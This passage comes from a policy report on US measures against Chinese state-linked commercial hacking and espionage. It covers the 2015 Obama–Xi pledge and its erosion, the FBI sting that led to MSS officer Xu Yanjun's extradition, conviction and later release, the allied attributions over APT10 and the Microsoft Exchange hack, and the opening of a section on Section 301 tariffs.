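Another explanation is that Xi wanted to stop army hackers from working for private gain. He was already cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and in February 2014 he took personal charge of a new party group on internet security. Unit 61398's alleged database work for a steel company may have been the kind of side business he wanted to end. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it was trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. Lewis thought that ending commercial hacking mattered little to China as a whole but was "a huge loss" for individual companies and army units.

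Some of the army's commercial work was authorised, however. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, cites US trade investigators' finding that in 2012 a state-owned oil company, CNOOC, asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas firms to strengthen its position in negotiations. An anti-corruption drive would not obviously end such requests. According to The Strategist, the army's hackers probably turned away from commercial targets after 2015 because the PLA was concentrating on military uses of hacking. Mike Oppenheim, a manager at FireEye, told FCW that consolidating the army's hacking units could also have caused an "administrative lull".

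The least flattering explanation for Washington is that China mainly learned to hide its hacking better. In Segal and Laskai's version, Beijing had already planned to move espionage from the army's relatively noisy hackers to more skilled ones in the MSS, so it gave up little by making the pledge and saved the summit. An early sign of such a move came in February 2016, when The Christian Science Monitor reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had evidence that China's civilian spy and security agencies were targeting foreign healthcare and technology companies to help the Chinese economy.

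FireEye's findings only partly fit this account. It saw no coordinated change in how the 72 groups worked. One group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, while another replaced some of its tools after a security report exposed them. A central order to hide better should have produced more uniform changes. But FireEye could count only the groups it detected, and the most skilled hackers would be the hardest to detect.

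Some of the hacking also shifted to targets in other countries. Segal cites the Russian security firm Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese attacks on Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016. One of the groups FireEye tracked apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014, but it went on to break into others in Taiwan, India and Japan and kept using hijacked computers in the United States. China seems to have reduced its attacks on American targets without giving up hacking in general.

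FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure together, and called the pledge "one point amongst dramatic changes". That is a fair reading, because the indictment and Xi's tighter control of hacking overlapped in 2014, and nobody outside the Chinese government can separate their effects. Daniel McWhorter of FireEye suggested that China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. If so, American pressure got Xi to commit to a change already under way. That commitment still had some value, since American officials could later accuse him of breaking his own promise.

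### How the pledge eroded

American officials disagreed from the start about whether China was complying. Glaser and Vitello report that in November 2015 the head of US counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, had seen "no indication" of change, while anonymous officials were telling The Washington Post that China's army had cut back its espionage. Both could have been right if civilian agencies were taking over the espionage from the army.

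FireEye's list of intrusions shows how hard it would be to prove a violation of the pledge. Between August 2015 and March 2016, a period that includes the pledge, a Chinese group broke into an American technology company and gathered files on navigation software, apparently to steal them. Such software has both commercial and military uses. FireEye wrote that it could not firmly classify such a theft without knowing who used the data afterwards.

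The two governments nevertheless kept up the talks, holding the first round in December 2015 and a second in June 2016. By August 2016, China's police ministry reported that the hotline was working. Donald Trump's administration replaced the talks with a new forum, which met on 4 October 2017 and is described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*. At that meeting, both sides declared that the understandings reached since 2015 "remain valid", Federal Times (2017) reported.

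Less than eight weeks later, prosecutors in Pittsburgh, whose office had brought the PLA case, published charges against three employees of Boyusec, a self-described internet security firm in Guangzhou. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm*, Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei hacked three companies between 2011 and May 2017, continuing well after the pledge. The victims were Moody's Analytics, a financial research firm; Siemens, the German engineering company; and Trimble, which develops satellite positioning technology.

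Prosecutors did not allege that the men worked for the Chinese government (Viswanatha, 2017, *U.S. Indicts Three Chinese For Alleged Cyberattacks on Moody's, Siemens*). They charged theft of trade secrets but not economic espionage, which they had charged in 2014. In May 2017, the security company Recorded Future and an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth had already linked Boyusec's hackers, known as APT3, to the MSS. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017) describes Boyusec as believed to work for the ministry.

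The omission mattered because the pledge covers only theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports. Without an allegation of state backing, the charges against the three men did not accuse China of breaking the pledge. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence they could show in court, or the administration may have wanted to avoid a diplomatic dispute. The charges had some effect, since Boyusec closed soon afterwards, according to Botek, in *Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei indictment (2017)*. But the three men remained at large, and closing a small contractor does not stop its staff from doing the same work elsewhere.

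Geller wrote in Politico that the US government avoided directly accusing China of a breach for some time. That changed in November 2018, after months of escalating trade disputes, when Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Bloomberg reported that he had seen a resurgence of hacking and attempted theft over the previous year, by people in China and sometimes by its government, and that the United States might respond with sanctions. But according to Reuters, he also said that compliance was "not black and white" and that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since the agreement. Experts who spoke to Geller, however, thought that hacking had returned to its earlier pace.

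The resurgence has several possible explanations. Segal and Laskai say that Beijing may only ever have wanted to stop getting caught, in which case hacking would have become visible again once the MSS had taken over and investigators had learned to recognise its work. They also suggest that Chinese officials saw little reason to keep the bargain once the United States was imposing tariffs and restricting Chinese investment. Burke adds that Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Obama left office, although the October 2017 statement is evidence against this.

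Burke also blames the wording, because the two presidents never defined the line between commercial and security purposes. Trump's administration then began to describe economic security as part of national security. That was close to what Beijing had long believed, and it made it easier for Chinese officials to argue that stealing advanced technology was a security matter outside the pledge. Christopher Porter, a strategist at FireEye, told Geller that the agreement "definitely worked" but had set a narrow rule that China kept working around.

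Neither government appears to have formally renounced the pledge. It has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so either side can abandon it by ignoring it. The two governments seem to have last reaffirmed it jointly in October 2017. By 2021 Burke was writing of the pledge's "erosion" and doubted that the wider rule against commercial hacking could survive without firm support from both countries. Trump gave the rule little support in May 2026, when he said that the United States does the same things as China.

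## Arresting an intelligence officer abroad: the case of Xu Yanjun

The Obama–Xi pledge covered only theft by hacking. In early 2018, Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, was trying to get an American engineer to bring a work laptop to a meeting, which the pledge did not prohibit. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting. He became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, and a jury convicted him. President Joe Biden released him in a prisoner exchange after he had served about a third of his 20-year sentence.

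### The approach to a GE engineer

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He usually invited foreign experts to lecture in China and paid their travel costs and a fee, as Davis (2024) explained in the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Yanjun Xu*. Before each visit, he discussed the technology he wanted with Chinese specialists from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The specialists met the visitor and afterwards assessed what they had learned. Xu also worked with colleagues who hacked or copied computers in the guests' hotel rooms while the MSS took the guests to dinner, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*.

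In March 2017 Chen Feng, an official at the Nanjing university, contacted David Zheng on LinkedIn. Zheng worked in Ohio as an engineer for GE Aviation, one of the world's largest makers of aircraft engines. He agreed to give a lecture while visiting family in China. He warned Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission.

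Zheng gave his lecture on 2 June. Chen introduced him to Xu, who called himself Qu Hui, claimed to work for a provincial science association, and paid him $3,500. Zheng seems to have had second thoughts. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Hull, 2018), the FBI's sworn account of its evidence, he asked the university to delete his slides and sent a version with some material removed.

Zheng specialised in composite fan blades. The fan is the large set of blades at the front of a jet engine, and composites weigh less than metal, which saves fuel. Asia Times explained that composite blades also allow a lighter case around the fan, because a composite case can contain a composite blade that breaks off. GE was the only company producing both parts in composites. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018) describes decades of trial and error and billions of dollars of research behind the designs.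 GE's test records would have been especially useful to a competitor, which could have skipped much of that work.

### How the FBI took over the correspondence

The FBI has not explained how it first noticed Xu. US officials found Zheng carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way back from China, according to *Tricked and Extradited* (Ingber, 2026), an interview with Bradley Hull, the FBI agent who swore the complaint. In November 2017, Hull and a colleague questioned Zheng for nearly eight hours before he admitted wrongdoing and agreed to help. Prosecutors promised not to charge him on condition that he never work in aviation again.

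Hull gave Zheng a script in English and Mandarin with a different continuation for each likely reply, so that Zheng could answer late-night messages from China without an agent beside him. The agents also had a search warrant for Xu's iCloud account, where years of backed-up messages and diary entries showed that Xu loathed his immediate supervisor. They therefore invented a difficult boss for Zheng, which won him Xu's sympathy and gave him someone to blame for any change of plan.

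To reach Xu, the investigators first had to get past Chen. Hull had Zheng offer to lecture again during Chinese New Year, when Hull knew the university would be empty, and Chen referred Zheng to Xu.

On 23 January 2018 Xu asked for information on "system specification, design process". With GE's cooperation, Zheng e-mailed him a two-page extract, marked as GE's confidential property, on how to contain a broken blade. Xu replied with a list of questions about composite blades and cases. When Zheng told him some of the questions concerned commercial secrets, Xu said they would discuss those in person. That answer made it harder for him to claim later that he wanted only public information.

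Xu then asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer. GE approved a heavily edited version, and on 28 February Xu told Zheng by phone that it was "pretty good stuff" and asked him to bring the computer to Europe. On 10 March he asked Zheng to download more, adding that "anything design related would work".

### The arrest in Brussels

Xu wanted to collect the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI preferred Belgium, whose government had agreed to help and whose law on economic espionage closely resembles the American one. Courts commonly refuse to extradite people for conduct that is legal in the court's own country, so the similar law would make the request easier to explain to a Belgian judge.

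Zheng told Xu that his team had to move to Belgium for work and that his boss was taking everyone to an Easter brunch, which left no time to reach Amsterdam. Xu was furious because he had official permission to visit the Netherlands and France but not Belgium, but he eventually gave in. FBI staff from the American embassy went out to brunch posing as the GE team, in case the MSS was watching.

On Easter Sunday, 1 April, police spotted Xu in central Brussels but lost him in the crowd. He came back to photograph the café where he was due to meet Zheng. Four plainclothes Belgian officers picked up Xu and an MSS colleague and carried them about 300 yards to waiting police vehicles. Xu had $7,000 in cash, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. The two men had four phones between them, and someone remotely wiped one of the phones shortly after the arrest.

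Belgium handed Xu over on 9 October. In the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officer Charged with Economic Espionage Involving Theft of Trade Secrets*, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, Bill Priestap, called the extradition "unprecedented". Su Bin, whom Canadian police had arrested in 2014, worked with military hackers but was not an intelligence officer. Xu's usual method kept him safe from arrest because the experts came to him. He risked travelling only when he believed that Zheng could not get to China and that he could obtain GE's files.

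### The trial and the appeal

Prosecutors charged Xu with conspiracy and attempt under both Sections 1831 and 1832. Both sections punish attempts, so prosecutors did not have to show that GE had lost anything. They needed evidence that Xu meant to benefit the Chinese government, and much of it was in his iCloud account. Agents found his MSS personnel evaluation, which Hull called "his spy CV", among more than five terabytes of data. Translating and sorting the material delayed the trial, and the pandemic delayed it further, until 2021.

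Xu's defence was that he wanted only publicly available information. But he had used a false name and a cover story, warned Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE e-mail account, and proposed meeting at a café where other GE employees would not see them. Employees of Honeywell, Safran and Boeing testified about other parts of the scheme. On 5 November 2021 the jury convicted him on all four counts, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. A year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years: 15 for economic espionage and five for trade secret theft.

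Xu appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, which upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024. It ruled on three main points:

- Xu argued that each conspiracy count combined separate schemes, so that jurors might have convicted him without agreeing on which one he had joined. The court answered that one agreement to steal aviation secrets is one conspiracy, even if it covers several companies over five years.
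- Expert witnesses may not give an opinion on whether a defendant had criminal intent. James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, had testified that Xu's actions were those of an officer "conducting espionage". The court held that Olson was comparing Xu's methods with normal spying practice, and that the trial judge had in any case told jurors to ignore any opinion about intent.
- Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses, including losses that a thief intended but did not cause. Xu argued that any figure for GE's loss was speculation. The court accepted the trial judge's estimate of about $50 million.

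That estimate assumed that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1% of GE's commercial engine business for a single year. Court officials had suggested a figure of $65 million to $150 million, based on the cost of developing an engine, while GE told Hull that losing the contents of the laptop would have cost it about $1.42 billion. The judge's method is conservative, and courts could use it for other secrets that have no market price, such as unreleased model weights.

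Xu also complained that other people convicted of trade secret crimes had received much shorter sentences, in one case 18 months. The court replied that they were company insiders, whereas Xu was a foreign spy who had targeted several companies over five years.

### The wider effort to obtain engine technology

Xu's approach to GE was part of a larger operation. Later in October 2018, prosecutors in San Diego charged two more Jiangsu officers, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, along with hackers and company insiders, over intrusions between 2010 and 2015. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, their main target was a turbofan airliner engine that a French and an American company were developing together. The Sixth Circuit's opinion describes Zha and Chai as Xu's collaborators in recruiting visiting experts.

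The hackers allegedly broke into suppliers in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon, and had help from inside the French company's Suzhou office. In January 2014 Tian Xi, an employee at the office, infected a company computer with malware that an MSS officer had given him. A month later foreign police warned the company about it. Prosecutors say the office's head of IT and security, Gu Gen, was also working for the MSS and tipped off the hackers, who had the domain linked to the malware deleted the same day. The hacking in these charges ended before the 2015 pledge, but Xu approached Zheng after it. The San Diego charges had the same weakness as the PLA indictment, because the department announced no arrests with them.

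Computerworld reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had connected these cases to the C919, a Chinese airliner. Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner* quotes CrowdStrike's argument that state-owned companies probably told the intelligence services which technologies they lacked. The first intrusion, in January 2010, came a month after the airliner's maker chose its engine supplier. That timing is weak evidence on its own, but Xu's meetings with Chinese aviation specialists before and after each visit are much stronger evidence. They show how information could pass from spies to industry, a link that Wang said nobody had demonstrated in the hacking cases. Industry may not have been able to use the information, however. When Asia Times wrote about Xu's case, China still depended on Russia for military jet engines, decades after it first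 tried to copy American ones.

Xu also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago whom he registered as an MSS agent in January 2014. Ji gathered background reports on at least nine people the MSS might recruit. According to the Justice Department, they included Chinese engineers and scientists, some of whom worked for American defence contractors. In 2016 Ji joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with useful skills, hoping to gain citizenship and a top-secret clearance. He later offered, unprompted, to photograph aircraft carriers for the MSS, not knowing he was talking to an undercover FBI agent.

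In September 2022, a jury convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army, but acquitted him of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department. He received eight years in prison. The foreign-agent charge did not require prosecutors to prove that he had stolen, or tried to steal, any particular trade secret.

### The prisoner exchange of November 2024

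When Xu was sentenced, Kenneth Parker, the chief federal prosecutor for southern Ohio, said Xu would "spend decades in federal prison". Biden's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) ended the sentence two years later, less than three months after the appeal ruling. Biden cited only "the national interest" and required Xu to leave the United States and stay away. Xu had spent a little over six and a half years in custody since his arrest in Brussels. Biden also freed Ji, in a separate grant of clemency, after Ji had served more than six years of his eight-year sentence.

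On 27 November the White House announced that China had released three imprisoned Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reported that Biden had granted clemency to Xu, Ji and a third Chinese prisoner, Jin Shanlin, to secure the Americans' release. According to the Associated Press (2024), China said that at least three of its citizens had returned, along with a fugitive it had been seeking, but did not name them. Given this and the condition that Xu leave the country, there is little doubt that he went home.

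The exchange weakens the deterrent to other MSS officers. An officer who expects Beijing to trade for him may expect to serve closer to seven years of a 20-year sentence. Seven years in custody is still a severe penalty, far worse than anything the five PLA officers are known to have suffered. The exchange may also have given China a reason to detain more Americans to trade for captured officers. In the *McCaul Statement on Return of Wrongfully Detained Americans from China*, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the three men's detentions as part of a "growing trend of hostage-taking".

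Xu's release did not undo the damage to the MSS. His devices and accounts contained more than 2,000 contacts, both sources and acquaintances, and the investigation led to further prosecutions. Engineers who consider selling secrets have less reason than an MSS officer to expect that Beijing would bargain for their release. Hull believes the sentence sent a message to the ministry and to potential recruits, but he offered no evidence that either group changed its behaviour.

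### Why such arrests are rare

The operation needed GE's help. Hull said that many companies dismiss a suspect employee when the FBI tells them about the person. If GE had dismissed Zheng, he would have lost the access that made him valuable to Xu. The FBI also reached Zheng within about six months of his lecture, while Xu still wanted more from him. Victims of hacking often discover a theft only after the intruders have what they came for, and by then investigators have nothing to offer as bait. The operation also depended on Xu travelling to a country that was willing to arrest him and had a suitable law. Investigators were also lucky that Xu regularly backed up his diary.

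In June 2026 Hull told Ingber that, to his knowledge, the case "remains unique". The nearest parallel is Italy's extradition of Xu Zewei on 25 April 2026, but the Justice Department describes him as a contractor who took orders from MSS officers, not as an officer himself. Police arrested him while he was on holiday in Milan with his wife, The Record reported, so the FBI did not have to lure him to a meeting. Hackers can steal files without meeting anyone, so investigators who want to arrest one usually have to wait for the hacker to travel abroad.

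## Naming China jointly with allies: APT10 in 2018 and Microsoft Exchange in 2021

A government that cannot arrest a hacker can still publicly name the state the hacker worked for and ask its allies to do the same on the same day. The United States organised joint attributions like this against China in December 2018, over the hacking group APT10, and in July 2021, over an attack on Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software. The second involved more governments than any earlier accusation of Chinese hacking. The United States imposed no sanctions either time.

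### How governments agree on an accusation

Intelligence agencies rarely claim certainty, so a government has to decide how much doubt it will accept before accusing another. According to the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* (2018), its National Cyber Security Centre assessed that APT10 was "almost certainly" behind the hacking and that it was "highly likely" to have a lasting relationship with the MSS. Neither finding meant that the MSS had ordered the hacking. Ministers made a political decision to hold the MSS responsible after considering both findings alongside "the broader context".

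Each ally decides for itself whether to accuse China publicly, using shared intelligence and its own agencies' findings. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compared 164 public attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, 109 of them American. A government could publish its own assessment at the same time as its allies, support another government's accusation with or without publishing its own assessment, or endorse the accusation later. Only some of the attributions mentioned evidence, and few gave a level of confidence.

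The European Union has no procedure for attributing an attack collectively. Soesanto (2021), in *The 19th of July*, explains that some members lack the means to investigate, and that governments don't want to share secret intelligence with all 26 others. The EU can issue a declaration only if all its members accept the text. NATO, which had 30 members in 2021, faces the same difficulty. Unanimity favours mild wording because the most reluctant government can hold out for it.

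Governments hope that Beijing will find it harder to dismiss an accusation as American propaganda if a dozen countries make it, and that repeated condemnation will establish a rule against the conduct. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that such rules have no effect unless breaking them has consequences. A shared accusation can prepare the way for shared sanctions. Governments can also issue a statement much sooner than they can bring criminal charges. The allies blamed China for the Microsoft attack four and a half months after the company disclosed it.

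### APT10 and the keys to other companies' networks

Many companies and public bodies pay an outside firm, called a managed service provider, to run their computers remotely. The provider holds administrators' passwords for its clients' networks, so a hacker who breaks into one provider can reach many clients. FBI director Christopher Wray compared such a break-in to stealing the keys of a maintenance supervisor for hundreds of apartments (Volz, O'Keeffe and Davis, 2018, *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*). The accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems, which had been helping victims since late 2016, named the campaign Cloud Hopper after the way the hackers moved between networks (PwC UK, *Operation Cloud Hopper*).

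On 20 December 2018 American prosecutors published charges against two alleged members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes the method in three steps:

1. The hackers installed malware on the provider's computers, disguised as ordinary operating system files, and used it to steal passwords.
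2. With administrators' passwords they moved into the clients' networks, where they could enter computers that had no malware on them.
3. They packed the files they wanted into encrypted archives and moved them to another client's computers, or back to the provider's, before sending them to their own.

The detour in the last step probably made the theft harder to notice, because the victim's records might show only a transfer to a company it already trusted.

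Prosecutors alleged that both men worked for a company in Tianjin, Huaying Haitai, and acted in association with the MSS bureau there. Zhang developed malware, while Zhu broke into networks and recruited other hackers. The campaign against service providers began by 2014 and reached victims in at least twelve countries. In an earlier campaign, which started in 2006, the group broke into more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. The group also took the personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. Prosecutors charged the two men with conspiracy to hack computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, but not economic espionage. American officials nevertheless said the hacking broke the 2015 pledge.

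At least eleven other countries criticised China within a day or so, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Bunch Of Countries Just Joined The US In Condemning Chinese Hacking* (2018). Britain's statement was among the firmest, and was its first to publicly name part of the Chinese government over a hacking campaign. Australian ministers likewise described APT10 as "acting on behalf of" the MSS in the Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018). Canada was more guarded. Its signals intelligence agency thought it "almost certain" that hackers "likely associated" with the MSS were responsible, according to SecurityWeek's *'Five Eyes' Nations Blame China for APT10 Attacks*. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, wrote in *Cyber campaign attributed to China* (2018) that it had "established links" between the MSS and the campaign.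 Japan condemned APT10 and urged Beijing to act responsibly, according to The Japan Times (2018), but did not publish its own finding on who directed the group. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden only posted tweets.

Most of these governments avoided condemning spying in general, since they also do it, and cited promises that China had made to them. Britain had its own 2015 agreement with Beijing. Australia and Japan referred to the G20's agreement, and New Zealand referred to one that the Asia-Pacific economies made in November 2016. The allies could therefore accuse Beijing of breaking its word to them without having to defend an American rule.

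### The sanctions that Washington held back

Nine days before the charges, The Washington Post's *Trump administration to condemn China over hacking and economic espionage, escalating tensions* reported that the administration also planned to sanction some of those responsible. According to Volz and his colleagues, officials had considered sanctions on the hackers and the organisations that benefited. The Treasury held back, partly to protect its role in trade talks with a 1 March deadline. Some officials complained privately that charges alone would do little.

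Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said on television that the Justice Department's action was "separate from the trade discussions", according to the South China Morning Post's *China accused by US and allies of 'massive hacking campaign'*. The reporting suggests that the sanctions were not separate, though the charges may have been. Seven years later, the United States halted planned sanctions on the MSS for another espionage campaign, again to protect a trade truce, according to Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025).

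The EU usually lagged behind Washington in blaming governments for hacking, but this time it acted first. In 2020 it sanctioned two Chinese citizens and a Chinese company over Cloud Hopper, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks* (2021).

### From selective spying to mass exploitation

Organisations run Microsoft Exchange on their own servers to handle e-mail. In early 2021, hackers broke into these servers through four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. They left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder return and give the server commands. Microsoft blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it believed was working for the Chinese state.

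For most of January and February, the hackers quietly stole e-mail from carefully chosen targets. In late February, shortly before Microsoft released a patch, they began planting web shells on seemingly any Exchange server they could reach, which left thousands of organisations open to other attackers. Other Chinese groups also exploited the flaws, and American officials feared that criminals would use them to lock victims' files for ransom.

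Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, put the number of affected servers at 140,000, mostly at small and medium-sized businesses, while the UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* gives more than 250,000. Neither explained how the servers were counted, and hackers did not necessarily enter every server with the flaw. Neuberger said the number fell below 10,000 within a week after Microsoft issued a simpler repair tool and the government urged businesses to use it. In April the FBI obtained a court order and deleted hundreds of remaining web shells from computers in the United States. These steps cut off the intruders' access three months before any government formally accused China.

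### What each government was willing to say

The accusations came on 19 July 2021. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) called the coalition "unprecedented", but its members did not all accuse China of the same thing.

| Government or body | Position on the Exchange attack |
|---|---|
| United States | "High degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with the MSS were responsible |
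| Australia and Canada | Blamed the MSS |
| United Kingdom | "Almost certain" that a Chinese state-backed group began it; "highly likely" that Hafnium is associated with the Chinese state |
| New Zealand | Blamed "Chinese state-sponsored actors" |
| European Union | The hacking came "from the territory of China", and Beijing should act against it |
| NATO | "Acknowledge" the statements of members that blamed China |
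| Japan | Did not mention it, but thought the Chinese government "highly likely" to be behind another group, APT40 |

The wording of the Council of the EU's *China* (2021) would also fit criminals working in China without the state's knowledge. NATO's statement condemned hacking only in general terms, called on "all States, including China" to behave responsibly, and offered Beijing a constructive dialogue. This supports Soesanto, who disputes the many news reports that NATO had condemned Chinese hacking for the first time.

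Soesanto also checked the official Twitter accounts of the EU's members and found that nine of the 27 had ignored the declaration. Only Estonia and Romania supported parts of the firmer accusations by the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Tweets are a crude measure, since every member had already accepted the text, but they suggest that many governments were reluctant to be associated with it. Norway, which belongs to NATO but not the EU, was bolder, linking the attack to a breach of its parliament's e-mail and summoning the Chinese ambassador.

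On the same day, the Justice Department unsealed charges against Ding Xiaoyang, Cheng Qingmin, Zhu Yunmin and Wu Shurong, whom the White House described as MSS hackers. The charges concerned hacking by the group APT40 between 2011 and 2018, not the Exchange hack. Britain and Canada linked APT40 to the MSS branch in Hainan province. The group's targets included defence and aviation companies, universities, and research on an Ebola vaccine.

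Soesanto thinks Washington used the Exchange attack, which had victims in most allied countries, to gather support for a case against APT40 that it could prove better. That would explain some of the mismatches. About two-thirds of the victims in the Hainan indictment were American, and only one was in the EU. European governments were more worried about another group, APT31, which had broken into the Finnish parliament, but among America's closest intelligence partners only Britain mentioned the group. The White House statement began with a complaint about MSS contractors running ransomware attacks for their own profit, and only Australia expressed similar concern.

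Governments were most willing to accuse China of attacks that had affected their own countries. If China stole one American company's model weights, allies might have no victims and little evidence of their own.

### Sanctions for Russia but not for China

On 15 April 2021, three months before the Exchange statements, President Biden expelled ten Russian diplomats, sanctioned Russian technology companies and restricted purchases of new Russian government debt. He was responding partly to the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence hid malware in updates to a widely used network management program and used it to enter US government agencies. NATO's members declared in the *North Atlantic Council Statement following the announcement by the United States* (2021) that they "support and stand in solidarity with" the United States.

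The comparison is imperfect because the United States was also responding to Russian interference in elections, and NATO's members also objected to Russia's violations of Ukrainian and Georgian territory. But the type of hacking does not explain why Russia received the heavier penalty, since SolarWinds was closer to traditional espionage than the indiscriminate attack on Exchange servers.

The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021) gives an economic explanation for the lack of sanctions. The United States and Europe trade so much with China that sanctioning it would have far greater consequences than sanctioning Russia. Goldsmith and Williams had made a similar point in 2018, noting that Beijing has often retaliated against foreign companies that depend on the Chinese market. Sanctions might also have kept European allies from joining. An American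 official told reporters that no country could change China's behaviour alone, and that the administration had "focused initially on bringing other countries along with us".

Soesanto suggests instead that American intelligence may not yet have identified the people behind Hafnium. That could explain why no charges over Exchange accompanied the statement, but not why the Treasury did not sanction the four Hainan defendants, or Zhu and Zhang in 2018, since prosecutors had named all of them. The economic explanation fits both years better. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chaired the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, complained that Washington treated China as if it had "a special immunity" and that the problem had lasted through four administrations.

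### Beijing's replies and counter-accusations

In 2018 China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fabricating facts", lodged an official protest and demanded that it drop the charges. It called American hacking of foreign governments, companies and individuals "an open secret". It also warned the other countries that their "deliberate defamation" could damage relations with Beijing. A state newspaper, the Global Times, presented China as a long-standing victim of the NSA.

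In 2021 Beijing responded differently to different accusers. A Foreign Ministry spokesman rejected the American accusations. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China also criticized Europe's statement as inconsistent with Europe's wish for more independence from Washington. The Chinese embassy in Norway asked for evidence. The ministry did not react to Japan's statement, and Soesanto suggests its silence may have been a reward for Tokyo's restraint in having a press secretary deliver the statement instead of a minister.

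China has also begun to make its own attributions, a practice Rupp and Paulus date to 2020. They cite its accusation that the NSA had broken into a Chinese military research university. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a study by American and Chinese researchers, found that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution were increasingly harming their relations.

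### Whether naming changes behaviour

Japan, one of APT10's main targets, is the best place to look for an effect. The Japanese security firm Macnica saw no activity of one kind from the group after October 2018 and suggested that exposure might have slowed it down. But this drop came two months before the joint statements. If exposure was the cause, more of the credit belongs to Intrusion Truth, which had linked APT10 to the MSS in August.

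Any pause in the hacking was short. In January 2025, Japanese police attributed 210 attacks since 2019 to MirrorFace, a group believed to have ties to APT10, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese hacking group has launched over 200 cyberattacks on Japanese gov't, firms* (2025). MirrorFace's targets included Japan's foreign and defence ministries and its national space agency. APT10 may have stopped operating in its original form, as CrowdStrike thought, without Japan becoming any safer.

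James Lewis of CSIS said in November 2015 that the charges against the PLA officers had "an amazing effect in China". But by 2024 he had concluded, in remarks reported by OODA Loop (2024), that naming had no effect because "they know you're not going to do anything".

Academic work gives some support to both views. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* points out that exposure may have no political effect, and that the result depends partly on how determined the attacker is. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* examines official attributions from 2000 to 2023 and argues that repeated accusations could gradually establish a norm. However, its detailed case is an Iranian attack on Albania. A norm that takes decades to form would also do little to help a company whose files are already in China.

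Governments have continued to name Chinese hackers and have sometimes imposed penalties. In March 2024 the United States and Britain accused APT31 of hacking politicians and others, and both sanctioned a Wuhan company and two men linked to the group. In May 2025 the Czech government blamed APT31 for an attack on its foreign ministry. In the *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), NATO's members again recognised a member's attribution without making their own. In *Cyber* (2025), the European Union's foreign policy chief recalled the 2021 appeal to Beijing and said that hacking linked to China had increased in recent years. Better detection could account for part of that increase, but European officials did not claim that the appeal had worked.

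## Tariffs as punishment for technology theft: Section 301

In December 2018, the Treasury held back sanctions over APT10 to protect trade talks that were partly about technology theft. In March of that year, the Trump administration had found that China was obtaining American technology through coercion, state-directed acquisitions and hacking, and in July it began imposing tariffs on Chinese imports in response. The tariffs eventually covered about $370 billion of goods a year, far more trade than any other American penalty for technology theft has affected. Most are still in force.

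### From investigation to tariff

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, penalise foreign governments for unfair trade practices. A case has four stages:

1. A company petitions for an investigation, or USTR opens one on its own initiative. It must also ask the foreign government for consultations.
2. USTR gathers evidence, usually through written comments and a public hearing. It normally has 12 months to reach a decision.
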